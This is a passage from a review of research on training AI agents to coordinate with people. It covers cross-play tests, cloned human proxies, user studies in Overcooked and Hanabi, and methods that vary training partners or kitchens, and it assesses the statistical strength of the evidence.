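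On ToolWOZ with 40% hidden in both training and testing, replacing GRPO with STAGPO raised the 2B model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% and the 4B model's from 74.8% to 81.5%. But the STAGPO agents in this comparison, unlike the GRPO agents, first trained briefly by imitating 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The 2B model scored only 67.1% with STAGPO alone, and adding the imitation to GRPO lowered its score to 62.5%. STAGPO therefore seems to help the smaller model, but only in combination with the imitation.

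The results for agents trained with full replies give less support to matching the training customer to the test customer. With 40% of sentences hidden in testing, the 4B STAGPO agent trained with full replies scored 80.8%, almost as much as the one trained with hidden sentences. A GRPO agent from the same imitation start scored 80.6%. For this model, the imitation start accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the original 74.6%, although these are single training runs. The 2B agents gained more from matching, 3.9 points, but this is within the spread between identical runs.

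No people took part in these tests. Real customers may be mistaken or inconsistent, and no note marks where they have left something out. How closely simulated customers resemble real ones is a separate question, and answering it requires recordings of real conversations.

### Pairing agents that trained apart

For games with two or more players, the usual test is cross-play. Researchers train several agents separately with the same method, then pair each agent with every other. The results go in a table that lists the same agents along the rows and columns. The diagonal shows how each agent does with its own training partner, and the remaining cells show how it does with agents it did not train with. Cross-play takes little extra work because the agents being tested also serve as the test partners.

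Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play for each of the five original Overcooked kitchens and had every pair play 500 games. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents averaged 214 points with their training partners and 96 with agents they hadn't trained with. In the larger Counter Circuit kitchen, the averages were 163 and 59, and some pairs failed completely. But in the Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the averages were nearly the same, at 259 and 257.

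An agent that scores poorly in cross-play is unlikely to work well with people, since it can't work well even with another agent trained by the same method. A good score is weaker evidence of how an agent will do with people, because agents trained by the same method can share a habit that people lack. In the previous section's game with payoffs of 10 and 8, any two self-play agents score a perfect 10 in cross-play, but they average only 3 with people.

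Something similar may happen in the Cramped Room, where trained agents stalled when Gessler and colleagues left plates on the counters. Those agents were ones that Carroll and colleagues had put online, so this isn't a direct comparison with the 257 points. But it shows that a kitchen that is easy in cross-play can still cause unexpected problems when an agent plays with a person.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

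Gessler and colleagues asked how much of the failure in Overcooked cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations and how much from clashing conventions. They gave the agents more varied situations without giving them new training partners. All ten agents played with one another, and the researchers saved every tenth situation from those games. They then trained each agent by self-play as before, but started each episode in one of the saved situations. They repeated this ten times during training and kept the total amount of practice the same. No two agents trained together, so they could not agree on a convention during training.

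The scores in the three kitchens with large gaps were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner / stranger | Varied starts: own partner / stranger | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 118 to 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 61 to 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 104 to 44 |

From this, Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. The results from the Forced Coordination kitchen support this conclusion well. In the ring, however, a 71-point gap remains, which a clash over which way to walk round would explain. The experiment also can't fully separate the two causes, because all ten agents practised from the same collection of situations, which may have led them to form the same habits.

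The team then built new kitchens in which partners do depend on each other's signals, because only one cook can see which recipe to prepare. A wrong dish can lose points. In a new ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained by self-play averaged 164 with their own partners and −12 with strangers. Varying the starting situations did not help, and the score with strangers was −16. In the animations, the researchers saw agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal that meant nothing to a stranger.

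Varied starts did raise the score with strangers, from 36 to 112, in a kitchen where the second cook can work out the recipe by watching what the first one puts in the pot. This is probably because the ingredients reveal the recipe, so the cooks need fewer private signals. Agents trained with a population of partners, using the method of Strouse and colleagues, had a smaller gap in this kitchen than the agents with varied starts, but only because they did badly with everyone, averaging 22 points with their own kind and 1 with strangers.

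### Test partners copied from human games

Cross-play partners may all differ from people in the same way, so a researcher can instead test with a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person. To build one by behavioural cloning, the researcher splits each recorded human game into one sequence per player. For every turn, the model receives what that player had seen and done up to then and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training raises the probability of the action the person chose.

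The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained clones of human Hanabi players on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The clones correctly predicted about two thirds of human moves in two-player games and about half in three-player games. But when copies of a clone played together, they often made a third mistake, which ends the game with a score of 0. This happened in 11 to 18% of their two-player games and 66 to 76% of their three-player games. None of the human games on record ended in 0.

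The compounding errors described in the previous section can also affect a clone used as a test partner. One odd move can take the clone into situations that the human records don't cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. If it breaks down halfway through a game, the final score is a poor measure of how the agent would have done with a person.

To make the clones sturdier, the team trained them further by self-play while penalising them for drifting away from their original behaviour. Training minimises

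(1 − λ) · L + λ · D,

where L is the usual self-play loss, D measures how far the new action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The finished proxies scored 0 in fewer than 1% of games and averaged about 23 points out of 25 with two players and 21 with three.

The penalty is essential to the extra training. In the three-player game, one clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, which suggests that the proxies understood its hints. When the team repeated the extra training from the same clone without the penalty (λ = 0), the new agent averaged only 6.93 with two proxies. It had lost the human conventions and hadn't found a good replacement.

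Playing well with the clones is weak evidence that the proxies resemble people, because the penalty is meant to keep the proxies close to the clones. Predicting moves from human games that the team had set aside is a more independent test. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of these moves, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones they came from, so they were slightly worse at predicting people even though they played much better. The proxies also give hints about as often as people do and know about as much about the cards they play, but players with different conventions could match on both averages.

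Each entrant in the challenge gets 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train on them. Entrants may also use 3,079 of the human games. Within those limits, off-belief learning, a method that uses no human data and avoids arbitrary conventions, did best in the two-player game, averaging 21.04 points. An agent trained with a clone built from the released games averaged 19.41. One trained with a clone built from the full collection averaged 22.59, only about 1.6 points more than off-belief learning.

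Some agents' scores varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Other-Play averaged 13.91 points but had a median of 19, which suggests that it either cooperated well or lost the game outright. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43, and 9.91 when its instructions described the human players' conventions. Its median was 0 in both cases, over only 100 games. Nobody has yet shown that these rankings hold with human players. The organisers call direct play with people the ultimate validation of their proxies and leave it to future work.

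### Do such tests predict results with people?

An automated test partner can be useful even if agents score differently with it than with people, as long as the agents rank in the same order. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compared the two rankings for five training methods in Overcooked, using a varied set of automated partners. The rankings differed only in the order of second and third place in the ring-shaped kitchen, and were identical in another kitchen.

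With only five methods, a random order would come at least as close to the human results as the one in the ring kitchen about one time in 24. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence because it comes from one kitchen. *ZSC-Eval* reports that its varied partners come closest to the human results overall, but in this kitchen an ordinary human proxy produced exactly the same order as they did.

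Researchers on automated negotiation had the same problem much earlier. *Automated agents that proficiently negotiate with people* points out that every revision of a negotiating agent needs a new group of people to test it. In *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010) tried using agents programmed by people as test partners. These peer-designed agents reflect some of their programmers' ideas about how to bargain and require no records of human play.

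Lin and colleagues compared how automated negotiators did with peer-designed agents and with people, in experiments with more than 300 people and 50 such agents. They concluded that peer-designed agents can make negotiators easier to evaluate and help in designing them. This supports using the agents to screen early versions, but it falls short of claiming that they can replace people. Someone writing a program may also plan a strategy more carefully than they would follow it in a live negotiation.

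The more recent *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses automated test partners that are slow and imprecise in the way people are. Two players land a spacecraft together in a game where one controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The automated partners react with an average delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, need a short pause between actions, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. The exact limits vary from partner to partner.

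In a pilot, 20 people playing alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained partners and 6.12 for unconstrained agents. Across 22 features of play, the constrained partners were at a distance of 4.12 from people and the unconstrained agents at 7.41. The constrained partners were still not very close, since two random halves of the human group were typically only 1.19 apart. The participants came from the researchers' department and their colleagues.

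Simmons and colleagues then trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner and tested them with new partners of each kind. The four kinds were the constrained partners, a population of separate agents, partners saved at three stages while they learned to work with fixed main-engine agents, and a single partner that learned alongside the agent. They tested each combination of training and test kind with ten separately trained agents and 15 test partners in 6,000 games.

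Agents trained with constrained partners averaged 203.4 points with new partners of that kind and 266.6 with other kinds. All the other agents did worse with other kinds of partner than with their own. Those trained with partners saved at three stages, for example, fell from 280.1 to 232.6. The constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so agents trained with them had more room to improve when they switched. The researchers warn that the changes therefore aren't comparable across agents, though they interpret the results as a sign that only the agents trained with constrained partners don't depend on how their partners were made.

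The results are much less dramatic when the agents are all tested with the same partners. With partners that none of them had trained with, agents from constrained training scored 4.5 points less than those trained with the population and 4.0 points more than those trained with the partners saved at three stages, both within the margin of error. They clearly outscored only the agents that had learned alongside a single partner, by 27.5 points.

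Simmons and colleagues had designed, but not yet run, a study in October 2026 to test whether this order holds with people. One hundred participants will play 20 games with each of the four kinds of agent, plus 40 games alone. The study will use ten separately trained agents of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. The cross-play scores support only one firm prediction, that agents trained alongside a single partner will do worse than the rest. If people do clearly better with one of the other three kinds than with the other two, there is a difference that matters and that the cross-play scores didn't show.

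## Agents trained with copies of themselves, paired with people

Many later studies reuse the Overcooked kitchens that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019 to test whether agents trained with copies of themselves can work with people. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each of the five kitchens makes this difficult in a different way. Cooks easily collide in the Cramped Room, and in the Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction of travel. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Neither cook can finish a soup alone in Forced Coordination, and in the Counter Circuit it is quicker to pass onions across the counter than to carry them round.

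The team tested three kinds of agent with people. The self-play agent practised with copies of itself. The group-trained agent came from a set of three that practised in every pairing, while the program kept replacing the weakest with a modified copy of the best. The clone-trained agent practised with a model that imitated human players. The team built this model from half of their recordings of human games and used the other half to build a second model, which served as the human proxy in tests.

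In simulation, the self-play and group-trained agents did very well in 400-step games when paired with agents like themselves. Their scores dropped sharply with the proxy, and they struggled to match even a plain clone of human play in the same role. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself.

### A smaller effect with real people

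Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

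The difference between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people work out an agent's habits and adjust to them, which the proxy can't do. Adjusting would mostly help the self-play agent, since it has more odd habits. That is plausible, but the two tests also used slightly different agents, because the team found better training settings after the study with people and reran only the simulations.

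The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 of about 300 games. In some of these, the participant did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew their partner was a program, and the researchers guess that the uncooperative ones wanted to see what would make it fail. With these games included, the clone-trained agent still clearly beat the group-trained one, but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

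The collisions in the ring and the long waits at the upper pot both come from this study. The clone-trained agent was more flexible in the same situations. It used both pots, and when it carried onions round the ring, it tended to go the same way as the person. But when it was carrying a plate to fetch soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way. From one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it also left most of the hard work to its partner.

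Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative, but they also measured how well each agent's behaviour predicts what people do. For every move a person made, they looked up the probability that a self-play agent would make the same move in that position. These probabilities were often very low, and the clones predicted people much better. This fits the idea that a self-play agent acts as if its partner were another copy of itself.

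### Equal scores, unequal ratings

In Hanabi, the team builds one pile of cards per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the scores that other researchers had reported for earlier agents:

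| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents from other training runs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Self-play, also trained to predict its own cards | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Learning to predict its own cards raised the self-play agent's score with unfamiliar programs from 3.0 to 21.1, but the agent averaged only 9.2 with people. Other-Play, which randomly relabels the card colours during training, did much better with people. Pairs of people on an online Hanabi site average about 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The agents' scores with people are rough because each person played only one game with each agent and the test used just two shuffled decks.

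For their own experiment, Siu and colleagues chose Other-Play and SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied which agent came first. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

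Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Of the eight comparison questions, only the one about which agent caused more mental work had no clear winner. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained that the agent threw away the information they gave it.

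The lack of a significant difference in scores among 29 people doesn't prove that the two agents perform equally well, especially as individual results varied widely. But an undetected difference can't easily explain why people preferred SmartBot. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

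Players' experience explains part of the split. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced ones did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to have a certain meaning, so they notice when their partner ignores it. They also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss how it went afterwards, whereas Other-Play is trained for partners who have learned to play without such agreements.

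The final score also doesn't show how a team got its points. A pair can reach 18 smoothly, or because the human keeps repeating hints and avoids the ones that confuse the agent, and these two games feel very different to the human.

The study compares a learned agent with SmartBot, a hand-written agent that had no training partner, so on its own it can't show what a different training partner would have changed.

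### A larger Hanabi study in 2025

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight agents with 241 people. Each participant played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was for practice. Participants also answered questions about each agent, and their answers to six of these added up to a teamwork rating out of 35.

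This time, participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The researchers' 2021 study had found a clear preference for SmartBot, though they describe the new result as largely in line with it. A different mix of participants may explain the change. Only 93 of the 241 people rated themselves as at least fairly familiar with Hanabi, and the less experienced players in the 2021 study had also rated the two agents similarly.

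Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. So people don't dislike agents just because they are learned, and an agent can become a well-liked partner without practising with a person or a model of a person.

The team's score correlated only weakly with people's ratings. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation was 0.20, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Agents' scores with unrelated programs predicted the ratings no better. Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, scored highest when paired with other programs, at about 16 points, but people rated them lower than the off-belief agents and scored fewer points with them.

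Participants could click a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the clicks that followed the agent playing a card, 43% were for a card the agent should have known couldn't be played. These mistakes made up about 1% of moves or less when the agents played with each other, and Other-Play and Any-Play made them most often. A few such moves may therefore hurt an agent's rating far more than they hurt its average score.

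The researchers estimate that if an agent discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points. But no agent except the random one did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate goes beyond the data. The study also tested only eight agents. Adding participants would make each agent's rating more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the same pattern holds for other agents.

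### How the design of a study affects its result

Carroll and colleagues had a separate group of about 20 people play with each kind of agent, so one group might by chance have contained better players. Suppose people's scores with the same agent have a standard deviation of 40 points. The difference between the average scores of two groups of 20 then has a standard error of about 13 points, so a study could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points. If the same 20 people play with both agents instead, and the difference between each person's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points.

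Having each person play with several agents creates a different problem, because people improve with practice. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose significantly from the first three games to the last three. If everyone had started with Other-Play, this improvement would have looked like an advantage for SmartBot. Varying the order balances out general practice, but people may also carry over habits from one agent to the next. For example, someone who has learned to walk clockwise to avoid one agent may run into another.

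It is hard to tell whether people are adapting to an agent or just getting better at the game. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) tested people and AI models in a card game that depends on timing. Only the people improved consistently over the course of the game with all five types of partner, which may partly be ordinary practice. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games, but teams of a person and an agent stayed at about the same level. The people working with an agent still changed their behaviour, taking on more of the deliveries and leaving more of the onions to the agent, but this had no visible effect on the team's score.

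People may also play differently because they know that their partner is a program. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports on a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other for a higher payoff. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which 40% of people did. Nobody used it with the AI. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate no matter what, which 40% of people did, compared with 15% with a human partner. Some of this change may be a response to how the AI played, rather than to knowing that it was an AI. Either way, a human proxy built from games between people would misrepresent how people treat this partner.

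Results also depend on which trained agent is tested, because separate training runs with the same method can produce agents that behave differently. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) therefore trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each participant. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) did the same with five. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) instead picked the best of five. Picking the best agent is a reasonable way to find out how people respond to a good one, but it makes the method look better than a typical training run would.

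Excluding participants can hide the problem a study is looking for. If someone stops cooperating because the agent keeps blocking the way, removing their games makes the agent look better. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) dropped 3 of 71 people from an Overcooked study because of missing data or passive play. Carroll and colleagues removed similar numbers of games for each kind of agent (11 to 15), so their study shows no clear sign of this bias. They also reported results with and without the excluded games, which lets readers judge whether the exclusions mattered.

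Ratings have to be collected carefully too, since a question like "which agent did you prefer?" prompts people to state a preference even when they hardly noticed a difference. It helps to ask about specific experiences as well, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* does when it asks participants whether the agent often got in their way and whether its behaviour was frustrating. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to validate questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

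### From short games to longer work

Carroll and colleagues decided which agent each person played with and kept the kitchens and rules the same. Their experiment is good evidence that changing the training partner changes how well an agent works with people, at least in these kitchens. It doesn't show whether the clone helped because it resembled people or because it behaved less predictably than a self-play copy, which let the agent practise in more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered the second explanation unlikely, because the group-trained agents should also have been more robust and still did badly. But three agents that keep training together may not provide much variety, and later cross-play experiments with varied starting situations make the second explanation harder to dismiss.

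The size of the effect in longer work is much less certain. At five steps per second, a game of 400 steps lasts 80 seconds. A person who needs a minute to understand the agent spends most of that game confused, but that minute would matter little in an hour of work together. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play eight short games in a row with each agent, a little over five minutes in total. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used single games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, both to give the agent and the person time to adapt to each other and to make the scores less random.

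More time with an agent could also make things worse, because a person who loses trust in it may stop giving it useful information, as some of the Hanabi players did with Other-Play. Participants in the 2025 Hanabi study earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to keep trying with a partner they disliked. Outside an experiment, they could stop using the agent.

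## Changing the training partners and testing the result with people

The 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues left it unclear whether the clone-trained agents had benefited from the clone's human habits or just from a less predictable partner. Strouse and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2021 by making the training partners more varied without human data. Researchers still use their method, Fictitious Co-Play, as a baseline for newer methods.

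### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play trains a new agent with 96 frozen partners, made by saving each of 32 self-play agents when it was untrained, half trained and fully trained. The method assumes that people differ mainly in their conventions and their skill. Separate training runs settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players. The new agent has to adjust to its partners because they don't learn while it trains.

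In simulation, including early versions of the training partners mattered more than the number of partners. The agent and a human proxy made 10.6 deliveries per game. Training the agent with only the 32 fully trained partners reduced this to 4.7, but training it with four partners, each saved at three stages, still gave 8.4.

In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 equals about 3.4 soups per game. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest, leading an agent trained with a human clone by 7.8 standard errors, an agent from a group that trained together by 8.2, and a self-play agent by 12.3.

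Participants' preferences were less clear-cut. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047) and would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons the team made. They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the group-trained one (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in score.

The comparison with the clone-trained agent is weak evidence about the value of human data in general. Strouse and colleagues built their clone from half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had used half of about 16. Training with varied partners can evidently replace a small amount of human data, but an agent trained with a better model of people might also have done better.

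### Are half-trained agents like beginners?

Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, object that the early versions don't represent human skill levels. They compared self-play agents at various points in training with people playing Overcooked. The agents learned in a different pattern from people, and a partly trained agent behaved very differently from a less skilled person. This is plausible because a beginner who has read the instructions knows that onions go in the pot and may just be slow at steering, while an untrained agent presses buttons aimlessly.

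Early versions of the training partners can be useful without being realistic, however. When Strouse and colleagues had people play with an agent that had trained only with fully trained partners, it delivered significantly fewer soups than the standard version (p < 0.001), possibly because people stood still for much of the game. Expert self-play partners hardly ever do this, so an agent that has trained only with experts may not have learned to carry on alone. With an untrained partner, such an agent made 1.0 deliveries per game, compared with 8.6 for the standard version.

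The objection still affects what one can expect from the method. If the early versions help because they do so little, they prepare an agent for a passive partner but not for typical beginner mistakes, such as bringing a plate too early and blocking the pot with it.

### Partners with different habits

Separate training runs can also end in similar behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, also from 2021, therefore rewards the partners for differing from one another. In the form given in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the reward at each step is

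r + α · H(p̄), where H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(a) · log p̄(a), summed over all actions a.

Here r is the ordinary task reward, p̄(a) is the probability of action a averaged over the population, and α sets the size of the bonus. The entropy H is higher when the probability is spread over more actions. If two partners reach a corner of the ring and both always go clockwise, H is 0. If one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, p̄ is one half for each direction and H is log 2, or about 0.69. Once the population is finished, a new agent trains with partners drawn from it, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

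Two partners who both choose their direction at random also average one half each way, so they get the same bonus of 0.69, even though an agent can't learn to follow a partner who has no consistent direction. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual partners leaves the bonus at 0.69 for the two consistent partners but reduces it to 0 for the two random ones.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses this corrected measure to compare populations of eight partners. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the maximum-entropy population scored 0.336 and the Fictitious Co-Play population 0.309, so the bonus made only a small difference. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, two of the maximum-entropy partners were almost identical, scoring 0.005 as a pair.

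### Partners with different aims

All the partners so far try to deliver as many soups as possible, even if some are bad at it. People may want something else, like the cook who dislikes onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proposes Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which gives some partners a reward of their own:

1. Choose a hidden reward for a partner, as a weighted sum of things that can happen in the game. For example, it might give points for putting tomatoes in a pot.
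2. Train partners by self-play with many such rewards, and discard those that behave too much alike.
3. Add partners from a maximum-entropy population.
4. Train the final agent with this mixed population, using the ordinary task reward.

The team tried leaving out the second step in three kitchens. The agent did much worse in two of them, even though the population was larger.

The team tested the method with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely, then tried to score as high as possible. After the free play, they preferred the Hidden-Utility agent to agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or a maximum-entropy population.

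When participants tried for a high score, the results depended on the kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages and the Coordination Ring, all the agents scored about the same. The Hidden-Utility agent did better in the Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the middle counter, and in a kitchen with three pots, where the other agents tended to ignore the middle pot. In the kitchen where tomatoes are far away, some participants preferred to cook tomato soup. The other agents often spoiled it by adding onions, and only the Hidden-Utility agent added more tomatoes. Its performance did not noticeably suffer when the person cooked onion soup.

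This is the most direct evidence that a training population has to include people's aims as well as their skills. However, the study had about a dozen participants and used a kitchen chosen to make such preferences matter. The method also needs someone to list in advance what a partner might care about, which is easy with onions, tomatoes and plates but much harder in most real jobs.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

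Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to self-play but changed the kitchen in every episode. Their program builds each kitchen as follows:

1. Take the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Place onions, plates, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them, then add a second set at random.
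3. Choose random starting positions, and turn the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.
4. Discard the result if it matches one of the five standard kitchens, which are reserved for testing.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent trains with a copy of itself for three billion steps to maximise its average return across these kitchens. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can learn a routine like "go to the third square from the left and press the button". This fails as soon as the pot moves, so an agent in changing kitchens has to learn what pots and onions are for. The method relies on the assumption that a way of cooperating that works in many kitchens will also work with many partners. It does not imitate differences between people.

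Jha and colleagues tested this with 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens, the Coordination Ring and the Counter Circuit. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, while the main agents it was compared with had trained in the kitchen they were tested in. Their agent still scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), but lower than E3T, a 2023 method in which an agent practises with a copy of itself that makes some moves at random, and also learns to predict its partner's next move.

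Participants nevertheless rated the new agent higher than E3T, and they rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher (p < 0.01). The agents trained in changing kitchens also collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent tends to get out of the way and follow the person's lead, which is pleasant but results in fewer soups when the person's plan is poor.

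Changing kitchens doesn't remove conventions altogether. Jha and colleagues also used a small grid game in which two players must go to different goal squares. Pairs of separately trained agents reached 0.93 of the maximum score in a layout that neither agent had seen. When the researchers added a second pair of goals, which created more ways to succeed, the figure fell to 0.40.

Jha and colleagues made a first attempt to vary the partner as well, combining changing kitchens with E3T's partly random partner, but the cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the agent needed a larger network and longer training to cope with so much variation at once.

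### Blocking situations

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, from May 2026, gets varied partners out of a single kitchen by penalising them for entering certain situations. It trains two policies side by side, one for the partners and one for the final agent:

1. Pick a situation that has come up in training, such as a cook standing in a particular corner with an onion, and mark it as blocked. Some versions block two or more.
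2. Train the partner policy by self-play, telling it what is blocked and subtracting a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to a blocked situation.
3. Train the final agent on the ordinary reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with the partner policy. The agent isn't told what is blocked.

A partner that avoids one corner of the ring has to find another way to make soup. It is competent but takes detours for no apparent reason, which is how the method assumes people behave.

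Blocking the only place where a cook can pick up plates would just produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much the expected return falls when it blocks a situation s. If this loss is ΔV(s), the probability of choosing s is proportional to

exp(−β · ΔV(s)),

where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first every situation is equally likely. By the end, the method chooses a situation that costs 2 points more than another only about 14% as often.

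Forty people played one-minute games in all five standard kitchens with agents from seven training methods. The State Blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and got the best teamwork ratings.

Some of this lead may come from the setup of the comparison. The team tuned the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen. Its version of Fictitious Co-Play used partners saved after 10, 20 and 30 million steps, so it lacked the untrained partners that may have helped the original so much. Strouse and colleagues had also trained their agents for a billion steps.

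The method takes its random moves and its prediction of the partner's actions from E3T. Without the blocked situations, its average cross-play scores are the same as E3T's in all five kitchens, so comparing the two methods shows what blocking adds. Blocking more than doubles the cross-play score averaged over the kitchens, from 126 to 279. In games with people, deliveries rise from 2.6 to 2.9, or about 12%. Most of the gain in simulation didn't carry over, though people's own speed limits how much an agent can improve the score in one minute.

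### Varying both at once

Later in 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* revisited the combination that had failed for Jha and colleagues. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains an agent in two stages.

In the first stage, several partners train separately by self-play, each in a stream of changing kitchens. The program saves them early, midway and late in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Six partners saved at three stages make a population of 18.

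In the second stage, the partners are frozen, and the final agent plays with a randomly drawn partner in a randomly generated kitchen. Let J(π, h, m) be the expected return of policy π with partner h in kitchen m. The agent maximises

average of J(π, h, m) over partners and kitchens − λ · L,

where L is a penalty for predicting the next situation badly, and λ sets its weight:

L = average of −log p(s′ | z, a).

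Here a is the agent's own action, s′ is the situation that follows, and z is the agent's memory, a list of numbers that summarises the episode so far. The agent uses the same memory to choose its actions.

The next situation depends on what the partner does, so good predictions require information about the partner. Suppose half the partners always go left at a certain corner and the other half always go right. An agent that can't tell them apart can only give each direction a probability of one half, for a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. If it remembers which way this partner went last time, the penalty can fall almost to 0, and the agent can also use that information to decide where to walk. Cross-play scores dropped clearly without the prediction term, though the team did not test that version with people.

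In the human study, 73 participants played in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. Each played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

The agent's memory gives some support to the idea that training stages resemble skill levels. A simple classifier could predict from the memory whether an automated partner came from early, midway or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied it to games with people, the participants it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The relationship was loose, and the classifier had to assign one of the three labels even to someone who resembled none of those partners. Even if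 Biswas and colleagues are right about how half-trained agents behave, the training stages could still capture a way in which people also differ, such as how quickly they get things done.

### Cheap tests and people give different rankings

CECP came first in all three of its Overcooked tests: cross-play, games with a human proxy, and games with people. This shows that tests without people can identify the method that works best with people, but they would also need to rank the other methods correctly to be useful for choosing between them.

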